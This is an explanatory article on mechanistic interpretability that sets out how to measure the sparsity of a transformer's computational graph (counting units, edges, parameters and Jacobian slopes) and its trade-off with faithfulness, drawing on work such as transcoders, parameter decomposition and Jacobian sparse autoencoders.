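# Measuring the sparsity of a neural network's computational graph and its trade-off with faithfulness

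## What a sparse computational graph is and what faithfulness means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. Researchers split a network into parts and map which parts feed into which others. This map is called a computational graph. They then look for a small piece of the graph that accounts for something the network does, such as choosing "is" over "are" after a singular subject. The graph is sparse if only a few parts and connections produce the behavior. A reduced version of the graph is faithful if it behaves as the full network does, and for the same reasons. Either property is easy to get by giving up the other.

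### A transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth it is the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

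The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's vector to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the original length, which it adds back. After the last layer, one more matrix turns each token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies the stream's vectors by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its result back.

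To draw this as a graph, one chooses some units and draws an edge wherever one unit directly affects another. The smallest useful drawing, from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), has three units and two edges. The first unit is one entry of the residual stream, the second is a neuron in an MLP layer, and the third is the entry the neuron writes to. If the first unit holds 3 and the first edge has a weight of 0.5, the neuron receives 1.5. With a nonlinear function that changes only negative numbers, the neuron outputs 1.5. If the second edge has a weight of −2, the neuron then adds −3 to the third unit.

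Real transformers are not like this, because the residual stream is a running sum, so each layer's input includes the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the weight matrices together gives a direct connection between any pair of layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with four layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Any neuron can directly affect any neuron in a later layer, so there are about 9.4 million possible edges between two layers and about 57 million across all six pairs, not counting attention.

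### The units researchers use

Neurons are the obvious choice of unit because they are already part of the model. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden activation vector of an MLP layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though. One suspected cause is superposition. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Neurons may still be a workable unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that roughly 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model with 8 billion parameters.

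A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many match concepts that people recognise. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, give a vector of 1,000 numbers and a dictionary of about 32,000 features as typical sizes, and in their experiments they allow 32 active features per token. An SAE describes the vector at one place in the network, but not the computation that produced it.

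Transcoders are meant to capture the computation itself. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda train a much wider MLP to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs, with a penalty on activity so that only a few of its hidden units (again called "features") are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues extend this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from a single layer's residual stream but helps to imitate the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one.

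Parameter subcomponents come from splitting a model's weights, whereas SAEs and transcoders work with activations. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it detects how much of one direction is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of another direction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a subcomponent by what it reads, when it is active and what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of their small model into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up being used, with an average of 205 in use per token. The subcomponents and a remainder term add up exactly to the original weights.

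The last option is to build a network that is easier to decompose. Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. The graph's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points at which a layer reads or writes a single entry of the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights. For these models, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model of similar ability. This approach also produces a new model rather than explaining one already in use.

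Rebuilding a model out of SAEs, transcoders or parameter subcomponents usually changes its behaviour somewhat, even before any units are removed. Replacement fidelity is how closely the rebuilt model matches the original. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of their test prompts. A circuit taken from a poor replacement may reproduce the replacement's behaviour perfectly and still be a bad account of the original model.

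### Few active units can have many connections

Counting the active units is not enough to measure the sparsity of a computational graph. Farnik and colleagues explain why with a comparison from programming. A person can reason about a Python function that takes 5 arguments, but one that takes 32,000 is nearly impossible to follow, even if every argument has a clear name.

Farnik and colleagues study a pair of SAEs, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output. At any token, 32 features are active in each. Each active output feature may depend on all 32 active inputs, which makes up to 1,024 edges for one layer at one token. The active inputs change from token to token, so over a whole body of text a single output feature may depend on many more. Ordinary SAE training doesn't discourage this. When Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the connections themselves, far fewer large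 ones remained, which suggests that the connections were dense partly because of how the SAEs had split the activations.

Whole-model graphs show the same effect on a larger scale. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have on the order of a hundred active features per token, yet their graphs can reach millions of edges for short prompts. For example, 20 tokens with 100 active features each give 2,000 units, which form about 2 million pairs. Even after the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often still has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of edges.

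Yan and colleagues describe a version of the problem for pieces of weight matrices. Linear algebra can split any matrix exactly into rank-one pieces, and sometimes a handful of these is enough to recover a prediction. But each piece reads from nearly every input and writes to nearly every output. For a matrix that maps 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 entries, one such piece has 3,840 connections, so ten pieces are only ten units but have 38,400 edges. Units and edges therefore need separate counts, and because methods define edges differently, an edge count is hard to interpret without the definition used.

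### Circuits, ablation and attribution

A circuit is a subset of a model's units and edges that researchers propose the model uses for one task. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, sentences that stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to a store, the last words are "John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name.

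Researchers check a proposal like this by ablation, which means switching units off and observing how the output changes. The crude way is to set a unit's activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later units may depend on the unit's usual level of activity. They instead replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. In the three-dot drawing, setting the neuron to zero means that the right dot receives nothing. If the neuron's average is 1, replacing its activation with that average means that the right dot receives −2 instead of −3, so only the part specific to this input is removed.

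Ablating everything except the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their weight-sparse models. The models could still do the task with only the circuit intact, and their performance dropped sharply when only the circuit was ablated.

Ablating millions of edges one by one is slow, so researchers usually choose candidates by attribution, an estimate of how much one unit contributed to another or to the output. In the drawing, the left dot contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the neuron. In a real network, the estimate typically relies on slopes, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. An attribution graph collects these estimates for a single prompt. Because they are estimates, a large attribution still needs to be checked by ablation.

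### What it means to match the model

Cross-entropy (CE) loss measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average, and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. The small model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a CE loss of 2.71, and the version rebuilt from subcomponents has a loss between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on which subcomponents they suppress and how. The typical probability given to the right token (a geometric mean) is 6.7% at a loss of 2.71 and 4.9% at a loss of 3.02.

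A reduced graph can match the model's average CE loss while making different predictions. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens on two prompts, and gives the right one a probability of 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second. A reduced graph that gives the right token 0.2 and then 0.8 has the same average CE loss. KL divergence measures the difference because it compares the two sets of predictions directly, regardless of which token is right. It is zero only when the predictions are identical, and here it is 0.83 on each prompt.

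Neither number measures how the predictions were computed. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model, a criterion that concerns only outputs. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected replacement model whose outputs match the original's exactly, but they warn that it may still use different mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about testing on a single example, since the circuit could be computing a very different function that agrees with the model only on that example. Full faithfulness requires the mechanism to match as well as the behaviour, but most published scores measure only behaviour, so they are better for ruling circuits out than for confirming them. Bushnaq and colleagues treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

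### Why a measurement needs two numbers

A graph with no units or edges is as sparse as possible, but it is useless. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, includes this case as a control. With every attention head in place, the model's margin in favour of the right answer was 0.55 on one kind of prompt. Keeping only the proposed circuit lowered the margin by 0.28, keeping a random set of heads of about the same size lowered it by 0.65, and keeping no heads lowered it by 0.69. Readers need these comparisons to judge whether a loss of 0.28 is good or bad.

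At the other extreme, the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself but explains nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that one could call the entire model a single component. This description would have one unit and no error, but the unit would be as complicated as the model it was supposed to explain. A count of units is therefore informative only when the units themselves are simple.

Between the extremes, size and faithfulness depend on each other, and reporting one without the other can reverse a conclusion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained against adversarial inputs, on the same name-completion task that Wang and colleagues used. The two models needed circuits of equal size to reach 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit to get close to complete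 faithfulness. Reporting size as a percentage can also mislead. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that *GKnow* (2026) examines, a circuit of 10,000 edges is less than 1% of the total but is still a lot for a person to read.

Most methods have a parameter that trades sparsity for faithfulness, so a fair comparison covers a range of settings. A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other setting is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Suppose one setting uses 100 units and raises CE loss by 0.1. A second that uses 120 units and raises it by 0.2 is worse on both measures, so it is off the frontier. A third that uses 50 units and raises it by 0.3 may be on the frontier because it is sparser.

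## Choosing what to count

A researcher measuring a graph's sparsity has to decide whether to count units, edges or parameters, and whether to count them for one token, one task or the whole network. The same graph can look sparse by one count and dense by another.

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes three properties that are often all called sparsity. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the model's weights are zero. A weight-sparse model also has sparse circuits if its neurons and residual stream entries are treated as the features. Sparse activations don't guarantee sparse circuits, so Farnik and colleagues had to penalise connections separately.

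### Units, edges and parameters

Yan and colleagues define both a unit count and an edge count. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, and each of their units consists of a column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second. The column holds the unit's read weights, r, and the row holds its write weights, w. For a set S of selected units:

units(S) = the number of units in S

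edges(S) = the sum, over the units in S, of ‖r‖₀ + ‖w‖₀

Here ‖r‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in r (its L0). The edge count excludes any unit for which either all read weights or all write weights are zero, because no signal can pass through it.

These formulas can rank two circuits in opposite orders. Suppose one method explains a behaviour with ten active units, each of which reads 768 channels (entries of the residual stream) and writes 768. That is 1,536 edges per unit and 15,360 in total. Another method uses forty units, but each reads only 20 channels and writes 20, which is 40 edges per unit and 1,600 in total. The first circuit has a quarter as many units as the second but almost ten times as many edges.

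Experiments by Yan and colleagues show how much the size of the units can contribute to a difference in edge counts. On a task that requires choosing a larger number, a transcoder needed 184,320 edges to keep full task performance, and their sparse factorization needed 12,303. A fully connected transcoder feature at that place in GPT-2 small has 3,840 edges, so 184,320 edges correspond to 48 features. The sparse units had 768 edges each on average, so 12,303 edges correspond to roughly 16 units. By this estimate, the sparse circuit has a third as many units but a fifteenth as many edges. The sparse factorization is also a slightly worse copy of the model, raising CE loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

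As a control, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix exactly into dense pieces. On the name-completion task, these pieces were competitive with the sparse units when the researchers counted units. The sparse units had a larger and more consistent advantage when the researchers counted edges.

Gao and colleagues count more finely, treating each point where a layer reads or writes one channel as a separate node. The earlier drawing of a single neuron shows their smallest possible MLP circuit, which has 3 nodes and 2 edges. Under the formulas above, the same circuit has 1 unit and 2 edges. One paper's node count can therefore be three times another's unit count for the same piece of network.

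Edge counts can also differ. When Yan and colleagues apply their count to a weight-sparse model, they add one edge for each neuron with a nonzero bias (a constant added to the neuron's input), so the smallest circuit can have 3 edges. In an attribution graph, a single edge joins two features directly, even if hundreds of channels carry the signal between them. Under either of the other definitions, those two features would have hundreds of edges between them.

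When methods use units of different sizes, comparing the number of active parameters is fairer than comparing the number of active units. Bushnaq and colleagues use it as one of three sparsity measures when they compare parameter subcomponents with transcoders. In their small model, a transcoder feature that reads the residual stream and writes to one layer's output has 768 + 768 = 1,536 parameters. A subcomponent of an MLP weight matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. A cross-layer transcoder feature in the first layer has one set of read weights and four sets of write weights, so it also has 3,840. Ten active units could therefore have 15,360 parameters or 38,400, depending on their type.

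The right count depends on what someone plans to do with the graph. Looking at examples for every unit and labeling it takes work that grows with the number of units. Tracing how the units produce an answer takes work for each edge.

### Deciding which subcomponents are active

Counting active SAE features is easy because an inactive feature is exactly zero. Counting active parameter subcomponents is harder because a subcomponent's activation is rarely zero and can be large even when it has no effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an attention subcomponent that responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It usually affects the output only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier, because it needs a matching signal from that word to change where the model attends.

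They therefore count a subcomponent as active if the model's output depends on it. A second network, also a transformer, takes the model's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a number from 0 to 1, called its causal importance, at every token position. If the number is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the model's output, and if it is 1, removing any of it should.

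To train this network, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a factor between its causal importance and 1, then measure the KL divergence between the outputs of the altered model and the original. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 can get any factor from 0.3 to 1, and one with an importance of 1 is left unchanged. They pick some of the factors at random and find others by searching for the combination that increases the divergence most. If the output changes, training raises the importance of the subcomponents responsible.

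A penalty pushes in the other direction by adding up the causal importances, each raised to a power p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 1 always contributes 1 to this sum, but an importance of 0.01 contributes 0.0001 when p is 2 and about 0.16 when p is 0.4. As p falls, small importances add more to the penalty, so the sum behaves more and more like a count of the nonzero ones. A true count would be useless for training because it doesn't change when an importance shrinks slightly.

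After training, the L0 at a token position is the number of subcomponents whose causal importance is above zero. This is how they arrive at the average of 205 given earlier, out of 9,972 subcomponents that are "alive", meaning that the model uses them at least occasionally. The layers differ considerably:

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Average active per position | Active as a share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|
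| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The first layer is the sparsest when measured by the share of its subcomponents that the model needs at a token, but the second layer, which has far fewer subcomponents, is the sparsest when measured by the number needed. The number is more useful for explaining a prediction, because the explanation can leave out the subcomponents that the model doesn't need at that token.

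The share also depends on the definition of "alive". The figure of 9,972 includes every subcomponent whose average causal importance is above one in a million. Elsewhere, Bushnaq and colleagues count only subcomponents that become active at least once per million tokens, and find 6,500 to 7,000. Out of that number, 205 active subcomponents would be about 3%.

The figure of 205 is an estimate, since it relies on a trained network's predictions of which subcomponents the model needs. Bushnaq and colleagues report that a long enough search can still find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal badly damages the output. Some of those subcomponents must therefore matter, so 205 is probably too low.

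### One token, one task or the whole network

A method can use few units per token or per prompt on average and still use many over a whole task. Suppose a task has 1,000 prompts. Method A uses the same ten units on every prompt, while Method B uses five units on each prompt and never reuses one. B is twice as sparse as A on an average prompt, but explaining the whole task means explaining ten units for A and 5,000 for B.

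Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, a hypothetical decomposition with one component for every training example. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own example and is inactive on all others. The L0 is 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but the decomposition is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the model works. Their training method rules it out by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of inactive components is switched on. The lookup table fails this requirement because the extra components would interfere with the active one.

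Feature splitting is a common, milder form of this problem, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, each for a different context. The number of active features per token may stay the same or fall while the total number to explain grows. In the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

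By contrast, some units are active at almost every position. Two attention subcomponents in the second layer of the same model, which together direct attention to recent tokens, are active at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. They add almost two to the average count per token, but a researcher has to explain them only once.

Each subcomponent in the decomposition has between 1,536 and 3,840 parameters, depending on the matrix it belongs to. The 205 subcomponents active at a typical token have between 0.3 and 0.8 million parameters in total, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million in the model outside its token embeddings. All 9,972 alive subcomponents have between 15 and 38 million. The decomposition therefore describes the computation at each token with far fewer parameters than the model has, but it may not describe the whole model with fewer.

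A count for a task falls between these extremes. Gao and colleagues either keep a node at all token positions or delete it at all of them, so their circuit for a task includes everything the task needs at any position. They then summarise 20 tasks by the geometric mean of the edge counts. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505. The geometric mean keeps one large circuit from dominating the result but also makes it easy to overlook, so the counts for individual tasks are worth reporting too.

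In a graph for a single prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents to account for their model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost". That count covers one prediction and all the token positions that lead up to it, so it is not comparable with the average of 205, which covers a single position and everything the model uses it for.

Even a complete count for a task can leave out connections that matter elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found a 9-edge circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit's main components, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges in the full model. Nine is the right count for explaining how the model closes strings, but explaining what those components do on other text also requires examining the other 32 edges.

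It is possible to combine the number of active units with the size of the dictionary by measuring the length of a description in bits. Bushnaq and colleagues do this when they group subcomponents that tend to be active together. Each time a group is active, it costs

log₂(k) + α × r

where k is the number of groups, r is the number of rank-one pieces in the group, and α is a weight that the researcher chooses. The first term is the number of bits needed to say which group is active. If each of the 9,972 alive subcomponents formed its own group, naming one would take 13.3 bits, and naming 205 would take about 2,700 bits per token.

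This measure doesn't replace a count over the whole network, because it omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. For example, naming the right entry in a lookup table with a million entries takes only 20 bits, however long the table is to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the omitted bits negligible for a large enough dataset. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but a lookup table grows with the data. They also acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

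### Connections that don't help the model

Counting every nonzero connection gives too high a number if many do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic measured how common such connections are in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They then described its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, and added a correction for the transcoder's errors so that the output matched the original model exactly.

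Their units are tokens, token positions, transcoder features and output logits. They calculated the direct effect of each unit on each other unit by multiplying the weight matrices along the path between them, and called the results virtual weights. Some of these connect tokens to logits, others pass through attention or involve features, and one group determines where the model attends. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

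The model can't set all of these connections independently. There are about 21 million direct connections from tokens and positions to logits alone, and they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 entries. When training strengthens a useful connection, others change as a side effect. Turner and colleagues call connections "interference weights" if they are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse.

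For example, the model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces, and the correct continuation after the piece "IN" is "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", a piece that never follows "IN" in the training data. If we ranked the connections from "IN" by size, the top-ranked connection would be one that can only make the model's predictions worse.

To find such cases, Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w from a token directly to a logit, the effectiveness on text where that token is present is approximately

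½ × w² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The full score averages this over all text, including the places where the token is absent and the weight has no effect. Suppose a weight of 4 points to a token with a probability of 0.00001, and a weight of 1 points to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their scores are 0.00008 and 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 1,000 times as effective because it affects a token that the model might actually predict.

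Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. This test is more direct but takes a lot of compute, since most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens. They estimated helpfulness for the model as a whole from a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens.

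Their results give several answers to the question of how many connections this small model has:

| Which virtual weights count | Share of the total | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All with nonzero effectiveness | 95% | 315 million |
| All that lower the loss on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| The most effective, if the loss may rise by 0.01 | 30% | 99 million |
| The most effective, if the loss may rise by 0.07 | 15% | 50 million |
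| The most helpful, enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| The most helpful, enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |

The model's loss on held-out text is 3.38, so an increase of 0.01 is small. A count of nonzero connections is therefore at least three times too high for almost any purpose. The rows based on helpfulness are less certain because they extrapolate from the sample and assume that the effects of removing weights one at a time add up when many are removed together. Some of the 47.6% may also be weights with no real effect whose average was positive by chance, although Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent remain helpful after a test for statistical significance.

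Ignoring small weights is a poor way to correct the count. At every level of sparsity, removing the smallest virtual weights damaged the model much more than removing the ones with the least effect. Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature that responds to line breaks gets its largest positive direct inputs from token positions, but it also receives nearly opposite position inputs through attention, and the two add up to a roughly constant value. An edge count would include both sets of connections even though together they have little effect on when the feature becomes active.

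Effectiveness has no natural cutoff either. For the token "IN", the scores span ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between weights that matter and weights that don't. The most effective weights in the model are overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the range. An edge count that depends on a threshold should therefore be reported with the threshold and the loss after removing everything below it.

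Even the lowest figure in the table is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units inflate the count. Some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and describing the same model with better units might take far fewer connections. The count of 8 million is therefore specific to this way of splitting up the model.

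Weight-sparse models don't need a threshold. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that their main advantage, despite the cost of training them, is that they are guaranteed to have sparse interactions and no interference weights. For ordinary models, the Jacobian is a continuous substitute for an edge count because it measures the strength of each connection at a given input.

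## Measuring connections with the Jacobian

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, one for each pair of input and output. In the earlier drawing, a neuron reads one entry of the residual stream with a weight of 0.5 and writes to another with a weight of −2. While the neuron is active, raising the first entry by 0.1 changes the second by −0.1, so the slope is 0.5 × 1 × (−2) = −1. When the neuron is inactive, the slope is 0. A table with few large slopes can therefore represent a graph with few edges.

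Farnik and colleagues used this idea to train Jacobian SAEs, which have few active features and few large slopes between features.

### A pair of SAEs around one MLP layer

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP layer and y the vector that leaves it. The input SAE encodes x as a vector of feature activations, s_x, and the output SAE encodes y as s_y. Both are TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations at each token and set the others to zero. In the main experiments, k is 32.

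Four steps lead from the input features to the output features:

1. Apply TopK to s_x. This changes nothing, because s_x already has at most 32 nonzero entries, but it matters for the slopes.
2. Turn the features back into a vector, x̂, with the input SAE's decoder.
3. Run the MLP on that vector.
4. Turn the result into output features with the output SAE's encoder.

Together these steps form a single function from s_x to s_y. Its Jacobian has an entry J_ij for each output feature i and input feature j. Training minimises

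loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ / k²) × Σ |J_ij|

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third is a coefficient λ times the L1 norm of the Jacobian divided by k², the largest possible number of nonzero entries, so it is λ times the average size of a slope. If λ is zero, the two SAEs train independently as ordinary SAEs.

In an early version, Farnik and colleagues trained the output SAE on the MLP's output for x̂. Training was unstable because the output SAE's data changed whenever the input SAE did. In the final version, they trained both SAEs on the model's real activations.

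### Calculating the slopes cheaply

With 32,000 features on each side, the full table has about 1 billion entries per token, or 1 trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are zero. An output feature outside the top 32 has an activation of zero, and a small enough change to the input leaves it there. On the input side, if an inactive feature rises slightly but stays outside the top 32, the extra TopK in step 1 sets it back to zero, so nothing later changes. For each token, only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs in which both features are active can have a nonzero slope, which is about a millionth of the table.

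This limit also holds for ordinary TopK SAEs. What the penalty can do is shrink slopes among the 1,024.

Each remaining entry is a sum over the neurons of the MLP:

J_ij = Σ_ℓ r_jℓ × φ′(z_ℓ) × w_ℓi

Here r_jℓ is how much one unit of input feature j adds to the input of neuron ℓ, φ′(z_ℓ) is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function at its current input, and w_ℓi is how much one unit of the neuron's output adds to output feature i. With one neuron, this is the calculation that gave −1 above. If two neurons contribute 0.3 and −0.3, the entry is zero even though both paths are active.

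Three matrix multiplications give all 1,024 entries, whereas automatic differentiation would need 32 backward passes through the function. Farnik and colleagues timed training on Pythia-70m, the smallest of the three open language models they studied. A pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes and a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

The formula applies to MLPs like GPT-2's, but most recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the Jacobian for the gated MLPs in Google's Gemma models. This Jacobian has one term for each signal and is still a short product of matrices.

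Extending the method beyond the MLP is harder. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) wanted to include the normalisation step before the MLP and the residual connection around it. The usual normalisation, LayerNorm, rescales a token's whole vector, so every entry of its output depends on every entry of its input. For 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small, this gives about 600 million slopes, compared with 786,000 for a function that treats each entry separately. Attention also mixes tokens, which raises the number to about 600 billion. Fillingham and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with an entry-by-entry function and fine-tuned their model to work with it.

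*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) avoids calculating the table by changing a small random set of inputs together and penalising the resulting change in the output. The paper proves that a quantity of this kind bounds the number of nonzero slopes from above and below. It applies the method to converting data from one domain to another, so the method still needs testing on SAEs.

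### Why the penalty uses L1

Slopes between active features are almost never exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones would give nearly 1,024 for any pair of SAEs. L1 is more useful because it is lower when a few slopes are large than when many are of medium size. The table compares two small Jacobians, each with two input features and two output features:

| Jacobian | Entries | Sum of squares | L1 |
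|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 45-degree rotation | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 2 | 2.83 |

Each output feature depends on one input feature in the identity and on both in the rotation. A penalty on the sum of squares would be the same for both, but an L1 penalty is 41% higher for the rotation. The L1 penalty therefore favours the set of features with fewer connections when two sets reconstruct the activations equally well.

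*[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the method, mentions tests of about a dozen penalties and reports slightly better trade-offs with one called SCAD than with L1. Unlike L1, SCAD stops increasing once a slope is large enough, so it shrinks the strongest connections less.

### The scale problem

Both L1 and a count above a threshold depend on the scale of the SAE's features. Suppose 24 of the 1,024 slopes are 0.5 and the other 1,000 are 0.001. The L1 is 13, and 24 slopes are above 0.01. If we divide every output feature by 1,000 and multiply its decoder vector by 1,000, the reconstruction stays the same and no connection changes, but the L1 falls to 0.013 and no slope is above 0.01.

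Farnik and colleagues rule out this extreme case by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. If an output feature were then a thousandth of its proper size, it would add only a thousandth of what it should to the reconstruction, and the error would be large.

The slopes can still shrink somewhat, since the paper describes no such constraint on the encoder. The output encoder's weights enter the slope formula directly, so smaller weights mean smaller slopes. Training could shrink these weights and leave the reconstruction slightly worse, or make up part of the lost activation with the encoder's bias, which adds to a feature's activation without affecting its slopes.

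To check for shrinkage, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The higher p is, the more the norm depends on the largest entries, and L∞ is the largest absolute value. If the penalty only shrank the slopes, all the norms would fall by the same proportion. In one layer of Pythia-70m, the L1 and L2 norms fell while the norms from L4 upwards stayed roughly the same. The slopes shrank slightly, but most of the change was a move towards fewer large slopes.

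Dividing every slope by the largest one before counting makes the count independent of overall scale, but not of changes in the scale of individual features. Suppose the 24 large slopes above belong to 12 output features, two each, and one of those features becomes 200 times larger. Its two large slopes are now 100, and the other 22 are 0.005 of the maximum. The number of slopes above 0.01 of the maximum drops from 24 to 2, although the connections are the same. A reader's comment on the announcement raises this objection more generally, saying that stretching the model's activations in one direction shouldn't change a measure of sparsity.

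*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how well two Jacobians agree by their cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale. But in many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features would have dominated this similarity because they aligned with the scaling weights of a LayerNorm, so the comparison was informative only with that scaling removed.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) uses a definition that avoids the problem. The paper studies data generated from hidden variables, and counts a hidden variable as connected to an observed one if the slope between them is nonzero for at least one possible input. Rescaling a nonzero slope never makes it zero, so scale has no effect. The paper proves that this pattern of connections can be recovered from the data, up to a relabelling of the hidden variables, if the generating function is smooth and loses no information.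 The definition is less useful for measuring Jacobian SAEs because one tiny slope anywhere in the data is enough to count a pair of features as connected.

Even with unit-length decoder vectors, the same threshold can mean different things in different models. Farnik and colleagues report the average absolute slope of each feature pair in their Jacobian SAEs. The median across pairs is 0.0087 in the layer they examined in Pythia-70m and 0.0007 in the one they examined in Pythia-410m. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore just above the median in the first model and about 14 times the median in the second. A difference between these models in the number of connections above 0.01 would mostly reflect the overall size of their slopes.

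### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 32 or 64 times as many features as its activation vector had entries. They measured the share of the 1,024 possible slopes that exceeded various thresholds, averaged over 10 million tokens. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, this share was much smaller for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones.

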